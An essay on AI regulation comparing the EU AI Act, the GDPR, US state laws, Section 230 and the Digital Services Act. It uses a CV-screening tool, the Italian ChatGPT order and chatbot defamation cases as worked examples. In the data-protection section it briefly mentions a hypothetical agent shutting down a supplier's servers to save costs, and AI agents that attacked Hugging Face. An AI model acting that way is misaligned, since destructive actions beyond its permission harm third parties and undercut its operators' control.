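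A toy part either fits in the standard's test cylinder or it doesn't, but there is no equivalent test for discrimination. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how manufacturers in other industries plot each hazard on a grid of probability and severity, often with three or five levels on each side, and then decide which squares are tolerable. Almost everyone would rate a broken arm as more severe than a bruise. It is less obvious how to rate an unfair rejection, or how to compare it with a loss of privacy, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has about fifty rights to consider.

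One option is to set a numerical threshold. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission might call for further investigation when a job evaluation system consistently scores protected groups 20 percent apart. An inspector could apply that rule, but it would let through a gap of 19 percent. In EU fundamental rights law, as Kaminski and Selbst explain, courts normally ask whether somebody has violated a right, not whether the measurable harm exceeded a certain level.

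The Act also has weaker checks for risks to rights than for risks to safety. AI that could injure people is often part of a product that a notified body must examine, whereas AI that affects people's rights mostly needs only a self-assessment by its provider. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) likewise find that the Act extends the product safety approach to areas that conventional conformity assessment may be unable to handle.

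Path dependence affects who enforces the law. The product safety template relies on market surveillance authorities, which have expertise in products but may know very little about discrimination. Finland planned to use ten existing market surveillance authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the main contact. But governments can choose other enforcers. Luxembourg and Malta picked their data protection authorities, Italy picked its cybersecurity agency, and Poland and Romania planned new bodies. Inherited institutions have therefore influenced enforcement without determining it, and inspectors in Malta and Finland may assess a CV-screening tool differently.

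Defenders of the design reply that the AI Act was never meant to protect rights on its own. Eike Graef and Paul Nemitz, two European Commission officials whom Kaminski and Selbst cite, argue that the EU's digital laws "are designed to complement and strengthen each other." A rejected applicant can still use equality law and the GDPR, which both predate the AI Act. On this view, product law makes the tool less likely to discriminate, and other laws deal with the cases where it discriminates anyway.

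Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can demand the documents that the AI Act requires providers to keep, which may contain evidence that no applicant could have collected. But the applicant cannot demand them, and has to hope that a public body takes an interest. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made some of these cases easier to bring. The EU's revised rules on defective products won't fill the gap, since they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data.

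Legislators responded to some of the criticism. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called the absence of affected individuals from the proposal a "blind spot." The final Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. It also requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys a CV-screening tool does not have to make this assessment.

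### A model with no single purpose

Almada and Petit's remaining theme is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. The problem was severe for the AI Act, which was still a draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, who could ask it to write a poem or rank job applicants. In *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) explains that this upset the draft because the Act's tiers depend on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model can perform tasks that nobody, including its developer, anticipated.

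The usual methods of product law do not work well for general-purpose AI models. If regulators classify a model by its most dangerous possible use, every chatbot is high-risk, even one used only for recipes. If they go by the provider's description, a model described as "a helpful assistant" is not on any list of high-risk uses. They could wait until another company builds the model into a hiring tool and regulate that company, but it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

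ChatGPT probably added urgency to a problem that EU lawmakers already knew about. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, adopted its position on the AI Act on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That text already had provisions on general-purpose AI, and 27 governments would not have agreed on them in six days. Still, Gstrein and colleagues describe legislators as surprised by the popularity of such systems in 2023, and the provisions changed a great deal afterward.

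In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed rules for "foundation models," which other companies adapt for their own products. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, said the aim was to cover the whole chain from the model to the final product. If a developer finds a language bias early, it can fix the bias once, before hundreds of other companies have built on the model. How to regulate general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed points in the negotiations, which ended on December 8 after a 36-hour session. The final text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model."

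Kaminski and Selbst observe that lawmakers inserted new provisions instead of rewriting the bill. The resulting chapter regulates models by their capabilities rather than their intended purpose. It has no conformity assessment or CE mark, and the Commission's AI Office enforces it in place of national inspectors. However, the chapter still applies only once a model is placed on the market, and it excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before then.

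The separate chapter covers models, so it doesn't determine when a finished product such as a chatbot is high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines make the provider responsible for excluding high-risk uses consistently, and a line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product to sort applications. This would close an obvious loophole, but it would also stretch the idea of intended purpose. A provider that has never mentioned hiring could be deemed to intend that use largely because it is feasible and foreseeable.

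Suppose instead that the provider consistently rules out using its chatbot for hiring, and an employer uses it to rank CVs anyway. The employer has changed the system's intended purpose, so under the Act the employer can be treated as the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to document the training data and test the accuracy of a model it rents. Few employers could do this, and many would not realize they had to.

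### Late standards and the 2026 postponement

The Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, an October 2026 briefing on the law's timetable, reports that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a new one in August 2025. They published one harmonized standard in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

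Part of the difficulty is technical. Engineers can usually break conventional software into components and check each one, as they would with an engine. Pouget and Zuhdi say that most machine learning systems are more like the human body, so people have to learn about them by testing, and a test may not predict what a system will do in a new situation. For this kind of reason, the main international standard on software safety recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. When the Commission's research center assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail.

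The other difficulty is who has the authority to set the requirements. The Commission's specification for HIV tests states how many experiments to run, who should carry them out and what score a test needs to pass. A similar document for CV-screening tools would have to specify how much unequal treatment is acceptable. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the people writing the standards felt they had neither the expertise nor the right to decide this, and consumer and digital rights groups agreed. These groups want such decisions to stay within the democratic process. But legislators had already written "appropriate level of accuracy" into the Act and left others to define it.

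The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the start of the EU's duties for AI uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in products under Annex I from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment systems. The National Law Review reports that the law entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

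A provider of CV-screening tools could have complied without standards, because the Act lets it assess itself either way. But it would have had to guess what level of accuracy an inspector might later consider appropriate, and risk a large fine if it guessed wrong. A big software company can pay for a careful guess more easily than a small one. The delay is therefore defensible, although it also lets employers use such tools for another 16 months without the Act's protections for applicants.

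The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes a larger change for machinery, which moves to the part of Annex I where sector laws impose most of the requirements and the AI Act has little direct effect. Small and medium-sized companies may now use a simpler quality management system, previously an option only for the very smallest firms. The Commission wanted to abolish registration for providers that use the Article 6 opt-out, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a shorter form.

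Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls these changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU has mainly given itself more time. This is a little harsh on the machinery change but about right for the CV-screening tool. Apart from the simpler quality system, the firm has much the same duties as before, and they start later. The only standard available to it in October 2026 covers quality management, and the firm still has no standard for how accurate or fair the tool must be.

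## Data protection: AI as the processing of personal data

An employer that uses the CV-screening tool already has duties under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, even though the AI Act has been postponed. Those duties depend on whether somebody is handling information about people, not on what kind of product the tool is or whether anybody has sold it, so they can begin much earlier than the duties in product law. A company that copies web pages to train a model has to comply from the first page with a name on it, perhaps years before it has anything to sell.

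### The GDPR's main terms

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. That includes opinions and false statements. Processing means doing almost anything with the data, including storing or deleting it.

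The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. An employer that uses a CV-screening tool is normally the controller, and the firm that hosts the tool is its processor. If the firm also uses the job applications to improve its own software, it becomes a controller too.

A controller needs a lawful basis, which is one of six permitted reasons for processing. Consent is the best known, but AI developers more often rely on "legitimate interests," which allows processing without consent if the company needs the data and the effect on people does not outweigh that need. Before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the controller must also carry out an impact assessment, in which it describes the processing, considers whether the processing is necessary and plans how to reduce the risks. If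 the risk remains high, the controller must consult the authority before processing starts.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A French law of 1978 already forbade companies and officials from judging a person's conduct solely on an automated profile. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

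The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could try to avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve the software's choices without reviewing them. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a German credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a ranking of job applicants that recruiters nearly always follow might count as an automated decision about the applicant in 400th place.

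### What the AI Act borrowed

At least four parts of the AI Act have a counterpart in the GDPR.

| In the GDPR | In the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Covers all fundamental rights, but only some deployers have to do one |
| Reach over foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor them (Article 3) | Reach over foreign companies that supply AI in the EU, or whose systems produce output for use there (Article 2) | Depends on the system or its output, not on whose data it handles |
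| Fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover (Article 83) | Fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent (Article 99) | The top rate is for banned uses |
| Information about the logic of an automated decision (Articles 13 to 15) | Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Applies even when a human made the final decision, but only to high-risk uses |

The GDPR's influence on the AI Act is clearest in impact assessments, because the Act lets a deployer build on the assessment it has already done under the GDPR. The Act also takes its definition of profiling directly from the GDPR. The GDPR's own approach to fines came from EU competition law, which had long allowed fines of up to 10 percent of turnover.

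The AI Act's reach beyond the EU draws on both product law and data protection law. Product law has always covered imports, so the Act did not need the GDPR as a model for covering imported software. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the Act also applies where only a system's output is used in the EU. That rule is much closer to data protection law than to product law. For example, a recruitment agency in Texas that ranks applicants for an employer in Lyon could fall under the Act without selling any software in Europe.

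The AI Act leaves out the GDPR's starting point, that processing is unlawful unless the controller can justify it. Under the AI Act, a company may build any system unless its use is on a list. The Act also leaves out most of the individual's power to enforce the law. Kaminski and Selbst explain that under the GDPR, a person can complain to a data protection authority and, if dissatisfied with its response, sue the authority in a national court. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation from the company.

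### Automated decisions in US state law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR, but some of Article 22 has reached it through state law. Virginia's 2021 privacy law lets residents opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects," a phrase that almost certainly comes from European law. California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that give businesses until January 1, 2027, to meet new duties on automated decisions.

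Colorado went further with its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, which would have required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required organizations that used certain high-risk systems to run risk-management programs (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026). The law never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before it was due to start. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government.

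Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It requires notice, records and human review. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) adds that companies must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days or face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the rewrite removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A job applicant will therefore be able to find out that software counted against them, but the law will not require the employer to check the software for bias beforehand. Other discrimination laws still apply.

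Colorado's replacement of its AI Act is a retreat, as lawyers usually describe it, but it is also a move toward data protection. According to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* (2026), the new law applies only to technology that processes personal data, and its provisions for explanations and human review resemble the European rights. It is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it also covers tools that "materially influence" a decision a human makes. DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

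### NIST's three frameworks

Colorado's 2024 law would also have given legal weight to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The law would have required companies to consider this framework or a similar standard when they designed their risk programs. People often describe the framework as a descendant of NIST's frameworks for cybersecurity (2014) and privacy (2020).

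The cybersecurity, privacy and AI frameworks resemble each other mostly in format. All three divide an organization's work into a few broad functions, split these into categories and subcategories, and let the organization draw up a "profile" of the outcomes that matter to it. The functions differ. The original cybersecurity framework used identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, which suit a company guarding something valuable against theft. The AI framework uses govern, map, measure and manage, because an AI system can do harm without an attacker. "Govern" had already appeared in the privacy framework, and the older cybersecurity framework added it only in 2024, following the other two.

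More importantly, NIST's AI framework, like its two earlier ones, sets no limit on how much risk an organization may accept. This matters less in cybersecurity, because a company that accepts too much risk is often among the victims, whereas an employer that tolerates a biased screening tool may lose very little.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. The Garante said the order would last "until ChatGPT respects privacy," according to PBS NewsHour's *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023).

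Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release from April 12, lists the conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had until April 30 to publish a clear privacy notice, ask Italian users to declare that they were adults, and let people, including non-users, object to the use of their data. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the lawful basis for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or legitimate interests instead. It also had to let people correct false statements ChatGPT made about them, or have the data erased if correction was technically unfeasible. OpenAI made changes within weeks, and the service returned.

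The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Its grounds included failing to report the leak, training models before identifying a lawful basis, and having no system to check users' ages. The regulator also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Rome's civil court annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

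The court's reason was that the wrong authority had made the decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop," a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to that country's authority, known as its lead authority. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's new subsidiary in Dublin. The Garante sent Ireland its evidence on continuing violations and kept the case on those it considered finished. The court held that it should have transferred everything, because a case moves to the lead authority if the company gains one at any time before a final decision. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, a court would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which authority had jurisdiction over them.

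Lawyers disagree about what happens now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, in which case nobody may be able to punish it. The article gives a hypothetical example in which a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, as they are now, and it ends all their investigations by opening an EU office a month before the first fine.

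The judge's concern for certainty is reasonable, but a rule for choosing which authority handles a violation should not leave it with none. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this question for every member state.

### Orders, fines and negotiations

By March 2026, no other European data protection authority had published a final decision about the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had opened investigations three years earlier. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026).

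Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has fined other chatbot companies. It fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, according to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that in July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, €158,000, partly because the company was late with its impact assessment. The Garante also restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data in early 2025.

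Regulators have achieved more through negotiation than through fines. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later, with clearer notices and a better way for users to object. The Irish authority also went to court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

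In the most recent example, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through users' agents. The companies have now promised not to do so.

Companies may cooperate because they fear large fines, but that fear should be fading. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine before it is payable. An order to stop processing, by contrast, costs a company money at once. Although the Garante's fine has changed nothing so far, its temporary order changed ChatGPT within weeks.

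### Whether a trained model is personal data

The Garante's condition about false statements suits a database, where a clerk can delete a record without knowing the correct version. A language model has no such record. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's text predictions. What the model can say about a person depends on a great many weights, most of which also affect what it says about other things.

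Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong date of birth for a local politician. The developer can block the answer with a filter, which hides the error but leaves the model unchanged. It can retrain the model without the pages that mention the politician, but this is expensive and may not help if the date was only a guess. It can also try "unlearning," which adjusts the weights to suppress particular information, but it may be hard to prove that the information is gone. A developer can therefore usually correct or suppress a product's output, but can seldom show that it has erased one person's data from the weights.

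Whether the law requires more depends on whether the model itself is personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it is. Models memorize some of their training text, and personal data keeps its legal status after it is published. If the right prompt makes a model repeat a stranger's phone number, the number must in some sense be in the model. On this view, people's rights of access and erasure could extend to the weights.

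Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, holds that a trained language model does not contain personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships that no longer refer to particular people. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's conclusion that a trained model lacks the "necessary direct, targeted association to individuals." Denmark's authority took a similar position. On this view, people would keep their rights over what users type into a chatbot and what it replies, but could not demand changes to the model.

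Hamburg's argument proves too much, because it would also exclude a compressed customer list, which contains no readable names but is undoubtedly personal data. But it would be awkward if one memorized phone number were enough to make a model personal data. A bakery that downloaded a free model to write its advertisements would then be storing data about strangers and would need a lawful basis for doing so. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that businesses would also have to check how somebody else had trained the model, which would take considerable effort.

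*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt in a particular application. A bakery's model might then contain no personal data for legal purposes, while the same model in a people-search service would.

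EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024) says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anybody could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries. The opinion accepts legitimate interests as a possible lawful basis for training and, as a last resort, allows an authority to order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model. If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, even if the training was unlawful.

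This position is the most defensible because it depends on what people can extract from a model. It is also the hardest to apply, because a developer may convince an authority that nobody can extract personal data, and a researcher may publish a new extraction method a month later.

### Harms that involve nobody's data

Data protection works best when the harm comes from what somebody knows, infers or decides about a person, as in surveillance, profiling or the unfair rejection of a job applicant. It can also protect people whom a product inspector might never think of. For example, somebody who connects an agent to their email gives it access to messages from friends and colleagues, who probably don't know the agent exists. In its December statement, the Irish authority treats these third parties as a central concern. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act does too little about agents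 that move personal data from one setting to another, such as from a private message into a work document.

The GDPR "applies only to personal data," as EDPB (2025) noted in webinar slides. If a developer removes every name from the biology papers it uses for training, and the finished model helps somebody make a virus more contagious, the developer may still have complied fully with the GDPR. The GDPR also doesn't cover an agent that shuts down a supplier's servers to reduce a computing bill, unless the servers hold personal data, and even then the data protection authority's job is to protect that data. When attackers break into a company and take its users' details, the GDPR normally requires that company to report the breach within 72 hours. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had taken such details, the most obvious duty to report would have fallen on Hugging Face, the victim.

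Defenders of data protection can reply that in Europe its authorities were nearly the only regulators able to act in 2023. The AI Act was still a draft, and no European consumer or product safety authority took comparable action against ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article argues that OpenAI would not have made its changes voluntarily. Outside Europe, other regulators could act. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI under consumer protection law in July 2023, and China's rules on generative AI took effect in August.

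The episode is a good argument for giving a regulator a broad law and the power to stop a service quickly, because the Garante did not have to decide what ChatGPT was for or wait for a technical standard. But it could act only because OpenAI had mishandled personal data. If OpenAI had published a good privacy notice, checked users' ages, established a lawful basis and leaked no data, the Garante would have had little reason to intervene, however dangerous the model was.

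## Social media: immunity, duties to assess risk, and suits over harmful design

American senators had no counterpart to the Garante's order against ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. That May, members of a Senate subcommittee repeatedly brought up social media while questioning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified beside Altman, agreed that "we acted too slowly." This lesson about timing would apply equally to other new products, such as pesticides, and doesn't identify the danger AI poses.

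Senator Josh Hawley drew a different lesson. Social media companies compete for people's attention, and he feared that AI models trained on personal data would do so far more effectively. His lesson was about content, because he expected the harms of AI to resemble those of social media. Altman rejected a similar comparison when Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about false information on polling places. "This is not social media," he said, explaining that people use a chatbot alone and that what it writes still has to spread by other means. But he accepted the lesson about timing and suggested that the government license the most capable models.

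Many campaigners linked AI regulation to social media regulation. In *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*, Carlton and Neikrie (2023) argued that many of the likely harms of generative AI, such as fraud, election manipulation and worsening mental health, were already familiar, though others were still emerging. They wanted AI rules to borrow ideas from social media bills, including safer design, access for researchers and a duty of care toward minors.

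### Who acted too late?

Congress legislated early on the internet, which complicates any simple lesson about timing. It passed Section 230, which shields online services from suits over what their users post, in 1996, when 16 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cited these facts in testimony to a Senate committee in March 2026, published as *Learning From Section 230*. He calls the statute a "meta-law," meaning a law that settles who will govern an industry rather than how. In his account, Congress's mistake was to grant an industry it did not understand a broad immunity that then proved almost impossible to change.

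Carson was arguing against proposals to bar states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Interviewed for *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes* (Anzalone, 2025), the law professor Mark Bartholomew pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 but did not testify before Congress until 2018. Bartholomew conceded that a patchwork of state laws was a real concern, and proposed minimum federal standards that states could exceed. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 to 1.

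The White House then tried other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a March 2026 legislative framework, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July. None of these is a statute. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for letting more protective state laws stand.

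The executive order asked for a federal law that would leave states' child-safety rules alone, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the House bill also preserves protections for minors. Even politicians willing to stop states from regulating AI had apparently accepted the lesson about content.

### Host, search engine or author

If a newspaper prints a reader's letter that falsely accuses a dentist of fraud, the dentist can sue the newspaper. If the reader posts the accusation on Facebook, the dentist can sue the reader but not Facebook, because Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

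Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York court ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, was legally a publisher because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all. In 1997, a federal appeals court held that the new law's immunity applies even when a service knows about a harmful post and leaves it up. Carson notes that a bookshop or other distributor could previously have been liable in that situation.

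The immunity does not cover content that a service helps to create. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In one case, the flat-sharing site Roommates.com was immune for what users wrote about their ideal roommate in an open text box, but not for its own search system, which filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether people had children.

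A chatbot asked about a dentist might quote a complaint from a review site and link to it, much as a search engine would, and courts have repeatedly protected search engines. It might instead confuse the dentist with a convicted fraudster of the same name. Every fact in that answer would come from a real website, but no website accuses this dentist of fraud. A plaintiff made a similar complaint about Microsoft's Bing in 2023. If the chatbot invents a conviction, it is hard to name anyone else who provided the information.

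The Congressional Research Service quotes scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from a "retrieval search engine" to a "creative engine," with less protection toward the creative end. It also gives the opposing argument that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it and predicts likely words from other people's text. Two trial courts have protected search engines' autocomplete suggestions on similar grounds. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman suggests that courts could come to treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators."

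But co-creation may not help the company much. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, so a user's share of the responsibility does not remove the developer's. Most published opinion leans this way. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested chatbots would fall outside the immunity. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is "the publisher of ChatGPT output." A policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it telling that Character.AI, which runs role-playing chatbots, had not raised Section 230 in its defense.

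Some people have therefore proposed changing the law. ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from a think tank that generally favors light regulation, urged Congress to extend the immunity to AI-generated content, arguing that many lawsuits would otherwise stifle innovation and eventually hurt consumers. That same year, Senator Hawley proposed a bill to explicitly exclude generative AI from the immunity. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

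Two rulings from March 2026 suggest that a platform's immunity under Section 230 may depend on whether its AI helped write the harmful content or its algorithms only spread it. Scammers had promoted Chinese penny stocks through Facebook advertisements, and two groups of people sued Meta before the same judge. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text. The judge refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that the scammers supplied the idea but "that language is still the creation of Meta." The other group, people the scammers had falsely presented as endorsing the investments, alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and lost. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge dismissed *Bouck* too in June, because federal securities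 law blocked the claims.

A company can win a suit even without the immunity. In 2025, a Georgia court decided a radio host's suit over a false accusation by ChatGPT in OpenAI's favor without ruling on Section 230. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases, still describes the immunity's application to generative AI as an open question.

A German court has faced the same question of whether to treat an AI system as a search engine or an author. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) notes that the ruling was an interim injunction. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder) explains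 that Germany's highest civil court had earlier ruled that search engines need not check results in advance, since they only point to other people's pages. The Munich judges held that a summary makes new statements, and that only Google can check them.

### "Systemic risk," from banks to platforms to models

The EU never gave online services an immunity as broad as Section 230. Since 2000, a host has been protected from liability for users' content only until it learns the content is illegal, and then it must act quickly. The Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps this rule and adds duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

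These very large services must assess their "systemic risks" every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. For example, a company should consider how playing clips without a pause might affect teenagers' sleep before it adds this feature to its video app. The services must also reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

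The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. If one bank fails, the banks that lent it money may be unable to pay their own debts, and the losses can spread until healthy firms elsewhere cannot borrow. The EU defined the term in law in 2010, after such a crisis, but its later laws use it for rather different things.

| EU law | What "systemic risk" means | What makes it systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervision (2010) | Disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the single market and the real economy | Failures spread from one firm to others |
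| Digital Services Act (2022) | No general definition, but four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and health, minors and well-being | Mainly the number of users |
| AI Act (2024) | A risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market | Reach or serious harm, which can spread "at scale across the value chain" |

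Platform law mostly uses "systemic" to mean that a service is very big, while finance uses it to describe how damage spreads. A feed that keeps ten million teenagers awake is a serious problem, but it isn't systemic in the financial sense, because one teenager's lost sleep does not cause another's.

The AI Act seems to draw on both the Digital Services Act and financial regulation. It refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, security and rights. The Digital Services Act had already used "actual or foreseeable negative effects" for much the same list, which is good evidence of copying. The idea that harm propagates is closer to financial regulation, and it suits models quite well, since a flaw in one model can reach every product built on it. The new element is capability, which the AI Act presumes from the computing power used in training, whereas the Digital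 Services Act counts users. The difference matters for a model that only two hundred engineers can use, because it may be very capable despite having no public audience.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to AI when a large platform adopts it. In January 2026, after users of X had its chatbot Grok produce sexualized images of real people, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks beforehand. In February it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling and autoplay were addictive and broke the law. The Commission had issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025. The duty to assess systemic risk had been in force for more than two years by then, but the fine concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

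### How to sue over a design

Product liability gave American plaintiffs a way around Section 230. The law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, such as a loose wire in one toaster, from a design defect, which every toaster of that model shares. Suppose a toaster keeps heating when the bread jams, and a kitchen burns down. The owner would typically have to show five things, though the details vary by state.

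1. The toaster is a product, and the defendant made or sold it commercially.
2. Its design was defective. In many states this means that a reasonable alternative, perhaps a cheap switch that cuts the power, would have made it safer.
3. The defect existed when the toaster left the manufacturer.
4. The defect caused the fire.
5. The fire caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

The manufacturer can reply that the owner misused the toaster, or that the switch would have made the toaster worse in some other way. Under strict liability, the owner doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Carelessness is the main issue in a negligence claim, which people often bring alongside a strict liability claim.

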